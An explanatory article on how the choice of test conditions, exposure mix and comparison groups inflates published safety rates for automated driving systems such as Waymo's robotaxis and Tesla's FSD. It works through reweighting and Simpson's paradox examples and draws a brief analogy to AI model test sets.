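# How choosing where to test inflates evidence that an AI system is safe

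## Safety rates, operating domains and comparison groups

A safety rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of opportunity for failure, such as crashes per million miles for a car or harmful answers per thousand requests for a chatbot. Developers publish these rates as evidence that an automated system is safe, but a rate depends on the conditions of the measurement as well as on the system. The same car will usually crash more often per mile in a dense city centre than on quiet suburban streets. The choice of where to test or operate a system, called domain selection, therefore changes the rate even if the software stays the same. A company that starts on easy streets out of caution gets a more flattering rate than it might have downtown, even if it didn't intend to.

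Automated driving shows most clearly how choosing where to test inflates evidence of safety. Automated vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and traffic researchers had been comparing crash rates for decades before the first robotaxis appeared.

### One published sentence, taken apart

In a June post, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported "94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries" than human drivers had in the same areas over the same period. Choosing a different kind of event, amount of exposure, comparison group or set of conditions could give a different percentage.

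The event here is a crash in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo vehicle, is seriously injured or killed, whoever was at fault. The reductions are smaller when milder crashes are counted too. Waymo's safety data page reports 95% fewer of these severe crashes through June 2026, but 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68% fewer crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its data end in 2024, so the choice of event may not be the only reason for the gap.

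Exposure is the amount of opportunity for failure, measured here in miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without a passenger. A crash count means little without the number of miles driven, since a growing fleet can have more crashes every year while each vehicle drives better. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities, advises reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. In its example, going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks like the same gain as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first change cuts crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

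The choice of comparison group determines the benchmark, which is the human crash rate that a company compares with its own. Waymo compares itself with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, including drunk drivers, distracted drivers and owners of old cars. This comparison is suitable for assessing how its vehicles affect current road safety. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but Waymo points out that nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Tesla uses two comparison groups for its supervised driver-assistance system: Teslas that people drive manually, and an estimated US average.

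The conditions are the places, roads, times and weather in which the driving happened. Waymo's figure covers driving on surface streets, not freeways, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

Waymo describes the comparison as "4 simple counts", which are the crashes and miles for its vehicles and for human drivers. The human benchmark for severe crashes is 0.21 per million miles, and Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes over its 271.3 million miles. That implies its vehicles had about three severe crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of about 95%. The three crashes were observed, but the 58 is an estimate from other people's crashes and miles, so it depends on every decision about the comparison group and the conditions.

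### Operational design domains and levels of automation

The operational design domain of a driving automation system is the set of conditions under which it "is specifically designed to function". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, takes this definition from the engineering body SAE International. The conditions can include geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry with the same definition, adds two examples. One is a system that works only on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a vehicle that stays inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

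A domain limits the driving a vehicle can do but doesn't determine how much of each kind it does. Two fleets with identical domains can have quite different exposure if one mostly serves an airport and the other mostly serves bars at closing time. Waymo runs a taxi service, so it drives largely where its customers want to go.

The division of labour between system and human is a separate matter, usually described with the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, restates Levels 1 to 5 in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), roughly as follows.

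| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steers, or brakes and accelerates, but not both at once | Drives, fully engaged throughout |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates together, in some circumstances | Supervises, fully engaged throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain | Nothing, as long as the vehicle stays in its domain |
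| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, and today's robotaxis are Level 4. The line between Level 2 and Level 4 matters a good deal for reading crash rates. A Level 2 crash rate belongs to a pair, the system and the person supervising it. If the system steers toward a parked truck and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the crash count stays at zero, so a low rate may reflect good software, alert drivers or both. With a driverless Level 4 vehicle nobody is on board to make the save. (Waymo's vehicles can still ask remote staff for information in confusing situations, so even there the rate describes a vehicle plus its support.)

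A Level 4 vehicle that stays within its operating domain also produces no data on how it would perform elsewhere, so its operator may have very good evidence about dry city streets and none about icy ones.

### What the US data sources contain

Crash counts for automated vehicles come mainly from a federal reporting rule. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, in force since 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if a Level 2 or automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For both kinds of system, they must report crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, they must also report tow-aways and some crashes that cause only property damage. Until NHTSA changed the rule in June 2025, any damage was enough.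 Companies now report a damage-only crash if they expect the cost to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. Raw counts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

NHTSA wrote the rule to find safety defects, and the reports are better suited to that than to comparisons. Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the counts for mileage or operational design domain. One crash can also generate several reports. Teoh and colleagues found 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records for Level 4 vehicles. The gaps are wider for Level 2 systems, because most of the cars are privately owned and a manufacturer may never hear of a crash. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed crash data can look worse than a rival simply because it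 learns of more crashes. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain at the time, which an outsider would want to know to work out where a system fails.

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated vehicles there to report collisions with any amount of damage. It has also collected disengagement reports, which count the occasions when a test vehicle leaves automated mode. These reports include test mileage, so anyone can compute a disengagement rate, but the rate is a poor basis for ranking companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that each developer chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so the rate mixes those choices with the quality of the system. Earlier reports also left out testing on private roads, in simulation and outside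 the state.

Researchers usually count human drivers' crashes using the police reports that each state compiles. These reports cover far more driving than any robotaxi fleet has done, but they miss the many crashes that nobody reports to the police. They also don't include mileage, so researchers take that from the Federal Highway Administration. Teoh and colleagues could split the agency's annual figures by urban area and class of road, but not by time of day or type of vehicle. A researcher may therefore know how many crashes happened at 2 a.m. but be unable to calculate the crash rate for that hour.

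Mileage data are even scarcer for automated vehicles, because no national rule requires operators to publish them. Waymo does so voluntarily. Other Level 4 operators release very limited figures or none, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, although they had crash reports from several companies. In January Senator Markey's office (2026) announced a bill, the AV Safety Data Act, that would make NHTSA require these figures. The text before the U.S. Congress would require monthly miles by model, major software version, road type, state and county, and by whether anyone was in the vehicle. For now, every public Level 4 crash rate relies on mileage from the company with the most to gain from a low rate. Waymo's figures are still worth considering because outsiders can download its crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation, although the mileage is the company's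 own count.

### Slices, mixes and confounders

Suppose a courier firm is late with 1% of its parcels to addresses in town and 10% of those to farms. Town and farm are slices, subsets of the conditions that each have their own failure rate. In a trial month, 90% of the parcels go to town and 10% to farms, so 1.9% are late overall. This 90–10 split is the test mix, the share of exposure that falls in each slice during testing. A customer hires the firm because of the 1.9% figure, then sends half its parcels to farms. This 50–50 split is the deployment mix, the share of exposure in each slice during real use. Now 5.5% of parcels are late, although the rate within each slice has not changed.

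A rival firm is exactly as good both in town and on farms, but 90% of its trial parcels happened to go to farms. Overall, it delivered 9.1% of its trial parcels late, which makes it look almost five times worse. The kind of address is a confounder here, a factor that differs between the compared groups and itself affects the failure rate. A confounder must meet both conditions. If the firms' vans were different colours, for example, this would not distort the comparison, because colour has no effect on lateness.

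Driving can be divided into slices such as freeways and surface streets, different parts of a city, and day and night. Time of day could plausibly confound Waymo's own comparison, because crash rates are generally higher late at night and, as Waymo acknowledges, the annual human mileage figures do not allow an adjustment for it. The direction of any bias depends on whether robotaxis do more or less of their driving at night than other cars do.

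For an AI model, test prompts or tasks correspond to test miles, and real use corresponds to driving on public roads. The failure rate is failures per task, and the slices are kinds of request, such as coding help or medical questions. Exposure matters here too, because a model with more users may accumulate more failures without being less reliable, as Lin and colleagues note. The comparison group might be an older model or a person doing the same work. AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a fixed collection of test tasks, not a comparison rate such as the human crash rate, so calling the collection a "test set" avoids confusion.

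### Three questions that one number tends to blur

People read a published safety rate as an answer to any of these:

- How often does the system fail in the conditions where someone tested it?
- Does it fail less often there than the alternative would?
- How often will it fail somewhere else?

The number of failures and the amount of exposure are enough to estimate how often a system fails where someone tested it. The courier's 1.9% is a correct figure of this kind, but its customer was wrong to use it as a forecast.

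Showing that a system is safer than the alternative requires a comparison group that matches on events, exposure and conditions. A low failure rate alone is not enough. An automated vehicle on easy roads could crash very rarely and still crash more often than the people driving around it. On hard roads, it could crash fairly often and still be safer than human drivers.

Forecasting failures elsewhere requires still more information, because the new conditions may contain slices in different proportions, or slices that never came up in testing. Even a well-matched comparison may not hold in other conditions. A 95% reduction on surface streets in Phoenix and Los Angeles does not establish how the system would perform on a snowy freeway, where it could do better or worse than human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues also warn against applying one manufacturer's results to another, so Waymo's record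 is not evidence about its competitors.

Waymo bases its decision to release a new version on a safety case, a structured argument with test evidence that the risk is acceptable. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process. Waymo also argues that good results so far build confidence in similar results as it expands into new areas. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on trusting how the company decides a release is ready, because it has not yet built up miles in those areas.

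## How the choice of test conditions changes a measured failure rate

The courier firm's late rate rose from 1.9% to 5.5% because more of its parcels were going to farms, not because its service got worse. Any failure rate that averages over different conditions can change in this way, and a short formula gives the size of the change.

### The mix formula

A measured failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in the separate slices, and the weights are the shares of exposure:

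measured rate = sum over all slices of (share of exposure in the slice × failure rate in the slice)

Let t be a slice's share of exposure in testing, d its share in deployment, and f the system's failure rate in that slice. With the slices numbered 1, 2 and so on:

test rate = t₁f₁ + t₂f₂ + …

deployment rate = d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + …

deployment rate − test rate = (d₁ − t₁)f₁ + (d₂ − t₂)f₂ + …

Shares always add up to 1, so any share that one slice loses must go to the others. If there are only two slices, easy and hard, the last line becomes:

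deployment rate − test rate = (d_hard − t_hard) × (f_hard − f_easy)

For the courier this is (0.5 − 0.1) × (10% − 1%), or 3.6 percentage points, which is the difference between 1.9% and 5.5%.

The test failure rate is lower than the deployment rate (favourable) when testing over-represents slices with low failure rates, and higher (unfavourable) when it over-represents slices with high ones. The two rates are equal if testing and deployment have the same mix of slices, or if the system fails equally often in every slice. With many slices, the effects of some differences in the mix may cancel out.

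"Low" here refers to the system's own failure rate, which may not match what people find difficult. Human drivers generally crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, but a driving system could have trouble with something found only on freeways. A slice with no test exposure is a bigger problem, because its term in the test rate is zero however often the system would fail there. The formula also assumes that each slice's failure rate stays the same between testing and deployment, which a software update could change.

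### One system, three percentages

Comparisons with human drivers involve two mixes, one for each group. Suppose an automated system and human drivers use the same region's roads, with these invented figures:

| | Crashes per million miles, easy roads | Crashes per million miles, hard roads | Share of miles on easy roads | Share of miles on hard roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | 1 | 6 | 95% | 5% |
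| Human drivers | 2 | 6 | 60% | 40% |

The system's overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 6 = 3.6. In the raw comparison, the system therefore has 65% fewer crashes per mile. This compares how often each group crashed on the roads it used. It is a poor measure of how well each group drives, because humans did 40% of their driving on hard roads and the system did only 5%.

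A fairer comparison of the driving keeps the roads the same. If human drivers spread their miles as the system does, their rate would be 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2, and the system's 1.25 is 43% lower. Recomputing an average as if exposure had followed a different mix is called reweighting. The 43% answers the question of how many crashes the system avoids on the miles it drives now, compared with people driving those same miles. (With real crash data this takes much more work, because researchers have to estimate human crash rates street by street or area by area.)

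Reweighting can also apply the human mix of roads to the system. The system's rate would then be 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 6 = 3.0, which is 17% below the human rate of 3.6. Crashes would fall by that much if the system took over all the driving in the region and kept the same crash rate on each kind of road.

All three percentages are correct. The system has half as many crashes per mile as people do on easy roads and just as many on hard ones. The 43% and the 17% differ only in the weight assigned to each type of road. The 65% also includes the drop in crashes that comes from the system mostly staying off hard roads.

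There is no single way to divide the raw gap of 2.35 crashes per million miles between the roads and the driving. If we first move human drivers to the system's mix of roads, 1.4 of the gap comes from the roads and 0.95 from the driving. If we first move the system to the human mix, 1.75 comes from the roads and 0.6 from the driving. The results differ because the system's advantage depends on the road.

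The 17% is the most fragile of these figures. If the system's rate on hard roads were 9 instead of 6, its overall rate would rise only to 1.4, still 36% below human drivers on the same mix. On the human mix, however, its rate would be 4.2, 17% above theirs. The fleet's own record might not be enough to detect the difference. In 10 million miles, the fleet would drive 500,000 on hard roads, where the expected number of crashes is 3 at the lower rate and 4.5 at the higher one. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

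Selection can also make a system look worse. Suppose a company sends the original system to hard roads for 80% of its miles to learn faster. It would measure 5.0 crashes per million miles, 39% more than the human rate of 3.6, even though its system is at least as good as human drivers on every road.

Real results vary by place. Teoh and colleagues' insurance-institute study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo overall. Claims Journal reported the study's city results as 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. If Waymo had driven more of its 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, the same cars would probably have shown a smaller overall reduction.

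### Ways of selecting conditions

Developers can end up with a flattering mix in several ways, some of them much easier for an outsider to spot than others.

Declaring a domain is the most open way to limit test conditions. The operator states where and when its vehicles drive, and they do not drive outside those limits. An analyst can then remove the excluded conditions from the human benchmark, as far as the data allow.

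A company's choice of easy routes within the domain is harder to detect, because two fleets with the same domain can drive on very different streets. To correct for this, an analyst needs each company's mileage by street type and time of day.

A company may also pick sites where it expects the system to do well, perhaps because they have mild weather or wide roads. Comparing the system with local human drivers does not fully correct for this, because its advantage over them may be unusually large at the chosen sites. Even a well-matched comparison there can be a poor guide to the system's advantage at the next site.

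Suspending service in bad conditions selects test conditions by time instead of place. The service area stays the same, but the recorded mileage excludes driving in heavy rain or snow.

A human can take over from an AI system within seconds when a situation gets hard, which changes the failure count as well as the exposure. Suppose a test car would crash 20 times in a million miles, but its safety driver prevents 18 of those crashes. The measured rate is 2 crashes per million miles, which is correct for the car and driver together but only a tenth of the rate for the car alone.

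### What California's disengagement reports can show

California's disengagement reports count takeovers of this kind, and the companies that file them also choose their own routes. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

Journalists have often used the reports to rank companies. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first of 29 companies with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second with 28,520.34. The comparison is less precise than these figures suggest. The companies had not driven the same streets, and safety drivers at a cautious company may step in sooner, which makes its rate look worse. Lin and colleagues cite earlier analyses that found large differences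 in operating conditions and reporting practices. The California DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Even one company's trend is hard to interpret. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, recorded 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, a change from one every 2,044 miles to one every 646. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi service that Nuro, Uber and Lucid hope to launch in San Francisco, and it may be right. But the rate could also have tripled because Nuro moved its testing to busier streets before the launch, or because it told its safety drivers to intervene earlier. The reports describe where and in what circumstances the disengagements happened, but to calculate a rate for each kind of street, an analyst would also need the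 miles driven on each.

Reporting rules can also make a company that is doing well look worse. Companies do not have to report disengagements when they operate under a deployment permit, so a company that moves its best-tested areas from testing to deployment removes those miles from its reports, and the remaining miles may be in newer and harder areas. The amount of testing also varies a lot from year to year. It was 4,498,066 miles in the year to November 2024 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025), about half the total for the year before or the year after. A change in the statewide disengagement rate could therefore come from a change in who was testing and where.

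In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, and Lin and colleagues note that California has since adopted updated rules with broader safety reporting. Under the proposal, companies would report mileage in both testing and deployment, driverless test vehicles that become immobilised, and hard braking during tests. Hard braking was defined as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and it would count only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. Counting only these roads makes the conditions slightly more alike across companies, but vehicles tested in heavy traffic would probably still brake hard more often than those tested on empty roads.

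### Suspending service when it floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, The Next Web reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles but did not yet have a permanent fix. In the meantime, it narrowed the system's "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

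A month later, heavy rain in Atlanta flooded roads before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for dangerous weather. Another empty Waymo reached a flooded road and stopped there. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage from Atlanta of a vehicle standing in water almost up to its headlights.

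Waymo suspended its Bay Area service twice in November 2026. It first stopped on 18 November, during heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Waymo said it had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record incident registry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The second suspension began on 23 November, before the forecast storms and unusually high tides arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

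When Waymo parks its fleet during a storm, it records no miles or crashes. Some people keep driving, and their crashes go into the annual data behind the human benchmark. This favours Waymo, but probably not by much. If storms bad enough to stop the service accounted for 2% of human miles and made crashes five times as likely, removing those miles would lower the human crash rate by only about 7%, which would shrink the insurance institute's 68% reduction to about 65%. People also drive less in such weather. San Francisco officials, for example, had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel before the second November suspension.

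Suspensions matter more for the evidence they prevent anyone from collecting. A fleet that always parks before a flood could drive hundreds of millions of miles and still provide almost no evidence about how it handles one. A crash count also leaves out some failures. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that on 18 November a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes in San Francisco and blocked one of the only passable lanes. The stop made a traffic jam worse but did not add to the crash rate.

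### Early sites that over-predicted later ones

Few cities have had robotaxis for long, so it is hard to check whether the first cities are a good guide to other cities. A study of energy saving provides a better test. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) examined a programme that the company Opower ran for US electricity utilities. Opower mailed households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save.

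By February 2013 the programme had run in 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. Each trial chose at random which households got the letters, so it gave a reliable estimate of the savings at its own site. In the first ten sites, with 508,295 households, the letters cut electricity use by 1.707%. To test whether early sites could predict later ones, Allcott used data from these households to predict the average saving at the other 101 sites, adjusting for household characteristics that affected the response, such as electric heating and home size.

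The later sites saved 1.26% on average. Adjusting the early results by reweighting households to resemble the later ones gave a forecast 0.41 percentage points too high, and adjusting them with a linear prediction gave one 0.66 points too high. These errors are roughly a third to a half of the actual savings. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

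The linear adjustment moved the forecast in the wrong direction. More of the later homes had electric heating, and electrically heated homes had saved more in the first ten sites, so the method predicted larger savings when the true savings were smaller. Reweighting crash rates has the same weakness, because it corrects only for the slices that the analyst has defined, and something else may be causing the difference.

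Savings fell by 0.173 percentage points for each year later that a site started. Some of this decline was deliberate, since utilities often began with heavy electricity users, who had more to save, before adding others. Much of the decline was unintended. Wealthier and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and people there also responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and saw smaller savings. Utility size had the opposite effect. Large utilities were more likely to sign up, but their customers seem to have responded less, perhaps because people in cities are less likely to know their neighbours. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later utilities.

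Allcott also describes a medical case. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

Unlike Opower's letters, which hardly changed from site to site, driving software gets updates, so a later city may get a better system than the first city did. The early Opower trials also got the direction of the effect right, as the letters saved energy at all 111 sites, by between 0.5% and 2.63%. Still, predictions based on the ten early trials were far too high, even though those trials were large, randomised and spread across the country, which is better evidence than a robotaxi company usually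 has about its next city.

Allcott suggests choosing evaluation sites at random from all the places where a programme might run. In the Opower data, random samples of sites predicted the overall average better than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined. Robotaxi companies are unlikely to choose their launch cities at random, but a company or a regulator could choose test routes at random within a city.

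### From "safe here" to "safe elsewhere"

People often go from a low crash rate to "it's safe", and from there to "it would be safe in other places too". With its missing steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. The system has failed rarely in the conditions where it has operated.
2. The alternative fails more often in those same conditions.
3. So the system is safer than the alternative in those conditions.
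4. The system will keep an advantage over the alternative in the new conditions.
5. So the system will be safer there too.

The first premise is a measurement, so the usual doubts about counting and small numbers apply to it. The second is easy to get wrong by using the human average for all roads, which in the worked example means using 3.6 instead of 2.2. The premise still holds there after the correction, and the system is safer than humans on its own mix. Eric Teoh, lead author on the insurance institute's study, limited his claim to this conclusion when he told Claims Journal that Waymo's vehicles have "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate".

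The fourth premise is the weak point. Miles driven in the old conditions cannot establish it by themselves, because they provide no comparison in the new conditions. In the worked example, the premise is false for hard roads, where the system has no advantage.

Teoh also pointed out that Waymo's vehicles don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. Human drivers do these things on all kinds of roads, so part of Waymo's advantage should carry over to new places. But an automated system may also have failures of its own, some of which appear only in new conditions.

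In April 2026, for example, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles handled closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo said the system had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. More miles on surface streets would probably not have revealed this problem.

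The fourth premise therefore also needs support from other evidence. For example, Waymo uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads when it expands (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The strength of such evidence depends on how closely the new conditions resemble the old ones.

### When restricting the domain is a safety measure

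An operator accused of choosing flattering conditions can reply that the purpose of a domain is to keep a system away from conditions it handles badly. Doing so prevents crashes, so the operator deserves credit for the low crash rate that results.

The worked example supports this reply. In the version where the system has 9 crashes per million miles on hard roads, suppose the region's traffic covers 60 million easy miles and 40 million hard ones. There are 360 crashes if people do all the driving, 420 if the system does all of it, and 300 if the system drives the easy miles and people drive the hard ones. Restricting the system to easy roads turns a 17% increase in crashes into a 17% decrease, and the operator can truthfully report half the crash rate of human drivers on the roads it serves.

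So the reply succeeds for a claim about the service as it runs, as long as the restriction stays in force and works. Waymo's freeway problems continued after the spring restrictions. California's DMV barred its vehicles from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", Paoletto reports. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Highway 280. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo said that the construction-site incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so the regulator would have had no reason to act on them if it had looked only at a crash rate.

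A restriction also works only if the operator notices in time that conditions have moved outside the domain. In Atlanta, Waymo had already tightened its flood limits, but the water arrived before the official alerts. Validas, a company that sells safety-engineering services, argues that recognising such a change as it happens is now often harder than defining the domain. It was writing about San Francisco's traffic jams on 4 July, when crowds and road closures around a fireworks display created conditions difficult to specify in advance. A storm forecast days ahead, like the one in late November, is much easier to avoid.

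When a robotaxi service stops for a storm, some of its customers stay at home and others drive. The operator's record leaves out crashes among those who drive, but any estimate of the service's effect on road safety should include them. In the example, the total of 300 crashes includes the 240 that people have on hard roads.

None of this helps predict the failure rate in the excluded conditions. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the safety claim. If an operator attributes its low crash rate to the roads and weather it avoids, it cannot also use that rate as evidence that it would be safe in them.

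## Confounding in crash rates for driver-assistance systems

A comparison of crash rates can mislead even if nobody uses it to predict how a system would do on other roads. For example, Tesla publishes the average number of miles between crashes with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, switched on, and compares it with the figure for other driving. FSD is a Level 2 system, and owners decide when to use it. The two kinds of driving also differ in their roads, cars and drivers, and perhaps in their weather, all of which affect how often cars crash.

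### What confounding is

To find out what FSD does to the crash rate, an analyst would need the rate that the same drivers would have had on the same trips without it. Nobody can observe that rate, so the analyst has to use a comparison group, such as people driving other Teslas manually. Confounding is the bias that results when the comparison group's rate differs from the rate the analyst needs. Call the crash rate with the system on r₁, the comparison group's rate r₀ and the unobservable rate r*. Then:

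r₁ / r₀ = (r₁ / r*) × (r* / r₀)

Here r₁ / r* is the real effect of the system and r* / r₀ is the confounding. If people use FSD mostly on trips that would have been safe anyway, r* / r₀ is below 1 and FSD looks better than it is. If they use it mostly on dangerous trips, it looks worse than it is.

A factor that results from using the system is not a confounder, even if it differs between the groups and affects the crash rate. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, reports 0.44 signs of driver fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD on and 1.34 with it off. The difference fits two explanations. Tesla's is that FSD makes driving less tiring. If that is right, less fatigue is one of the ways FSD prevents crashes, and adjusting for it would hide part of the benefit. The other is that people tend to switch FSD on when they are already fresh. In that case, fatigue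 is a confounder and an analyst should adjust for it.

Confounding and domain selection are different problems, although they often occur together. Suppose people use a system only on freeways, and an analyst compares it with human drivers on the same freeways at the same hours. The comparison may be fair, but domain selection limits what it can show about city streets. If the analyst instead compares the system with human drivers on all roads, the comparison is confounded, and even the claim that the system is safer on freeways may be false.

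### Simpson's paradox

Confounding can exaggerate a system's safety advantage, and it can also make a less safe system look safer. In these invented figures, a system has a higher crash rate than manual driving on every kind of road but a much lower crash rate overall.

| | Freeways | Other roads | All roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System: crashes / million miles | 54 / 90 | 24 / 10 | 78 / 100 |
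| System: crashes per million miles | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.78 |
| Manual: crashes / million miles | 15 / 30 | 140 / 70 | 155 / 100 |
| Manual: crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.55 |

The system crashes 20% more often than manual driving on freeways and 20% more often elsewhere. Its overall crash rate is still half the manual rate because it does 90% of its driving on freeways, where crashes are less common. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. The reversal happens here only if the system and manual drivers use very different mixes of roads and those roads differ greatly in risk. If either difference is smaller, the pooled figure overstates or understates the effect without reversing it.

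### Tesla's headline comparison

In November 2025 Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion FSD miles in North America, or one every 5,109,476 miles. It estimated the US average at one every 698,781 miles. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) quotes the company telling drivers that with FSD on they were "7x less likely to be involved in an accident". Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a similar rate from a later update, with 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million.

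Tesla describes the comparison with manually driven Teslas as "the most direct and statistically valid", because all the cars come from one fleet and record crashes in the same way. In its view, the comparison with the US average only reinforces a result that is already clear.

Tesla is right that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is better than comparing it with the US average, but it gives a much smaller number. From January to October 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features (such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings) had one major collision every 1.97 million miles, 2.8 times the distance for the US average. Teslas with FSD on went about 2.6 times as far as those cars between major collisions. Multiplying the two ratios gives the headline figure of about 7.3. This is approximate because the periods do not match exactly. The factor of 2.8 does not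 come from using FSD, and the factor of 2.6 could still be confounded, first of all by differences in the roads driven.

### How much road type matters

Freeways have no junctions, few pedestrians, and usually a barrier between opposing lanes. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets in five urban areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, and the stretch from San Francisco to San Jose. The researchers, who all work for Waymo, divided passenger-vehicle crashes from 2023 police data by official mileage estimates.

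The rate of injury crashes was 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the area, and the rate of fatal crashes was 1.2 to 5.3 times as high. A benchmark that covers all roads therefore makes a system look safer than it is if people use it mainly on freeways, and less safe than it is if it stays on surface streets.

Crash rates also vary by location, even on the same type of road. Freeway injury crashes were nearly 3.5 times as frequent in Atlanta (2.4 per million miles) as in Phoenix (0.7 per million miles). Where FSD users live could therefore raise or lower Tesla's figures, and the company's comparisons for North America do not separate cities or states.

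### Goodall's reanalysis of Autopilot

Before FSD became widely available, Tesla published similar figures for Autopilot, an older Level 2 system that people used mainly on freeways. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tested how much of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from the roads where people used it. Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021 gave only miles per crash, without crash counts, total mileage or road types, so Goodall had to use other sources for the rest.

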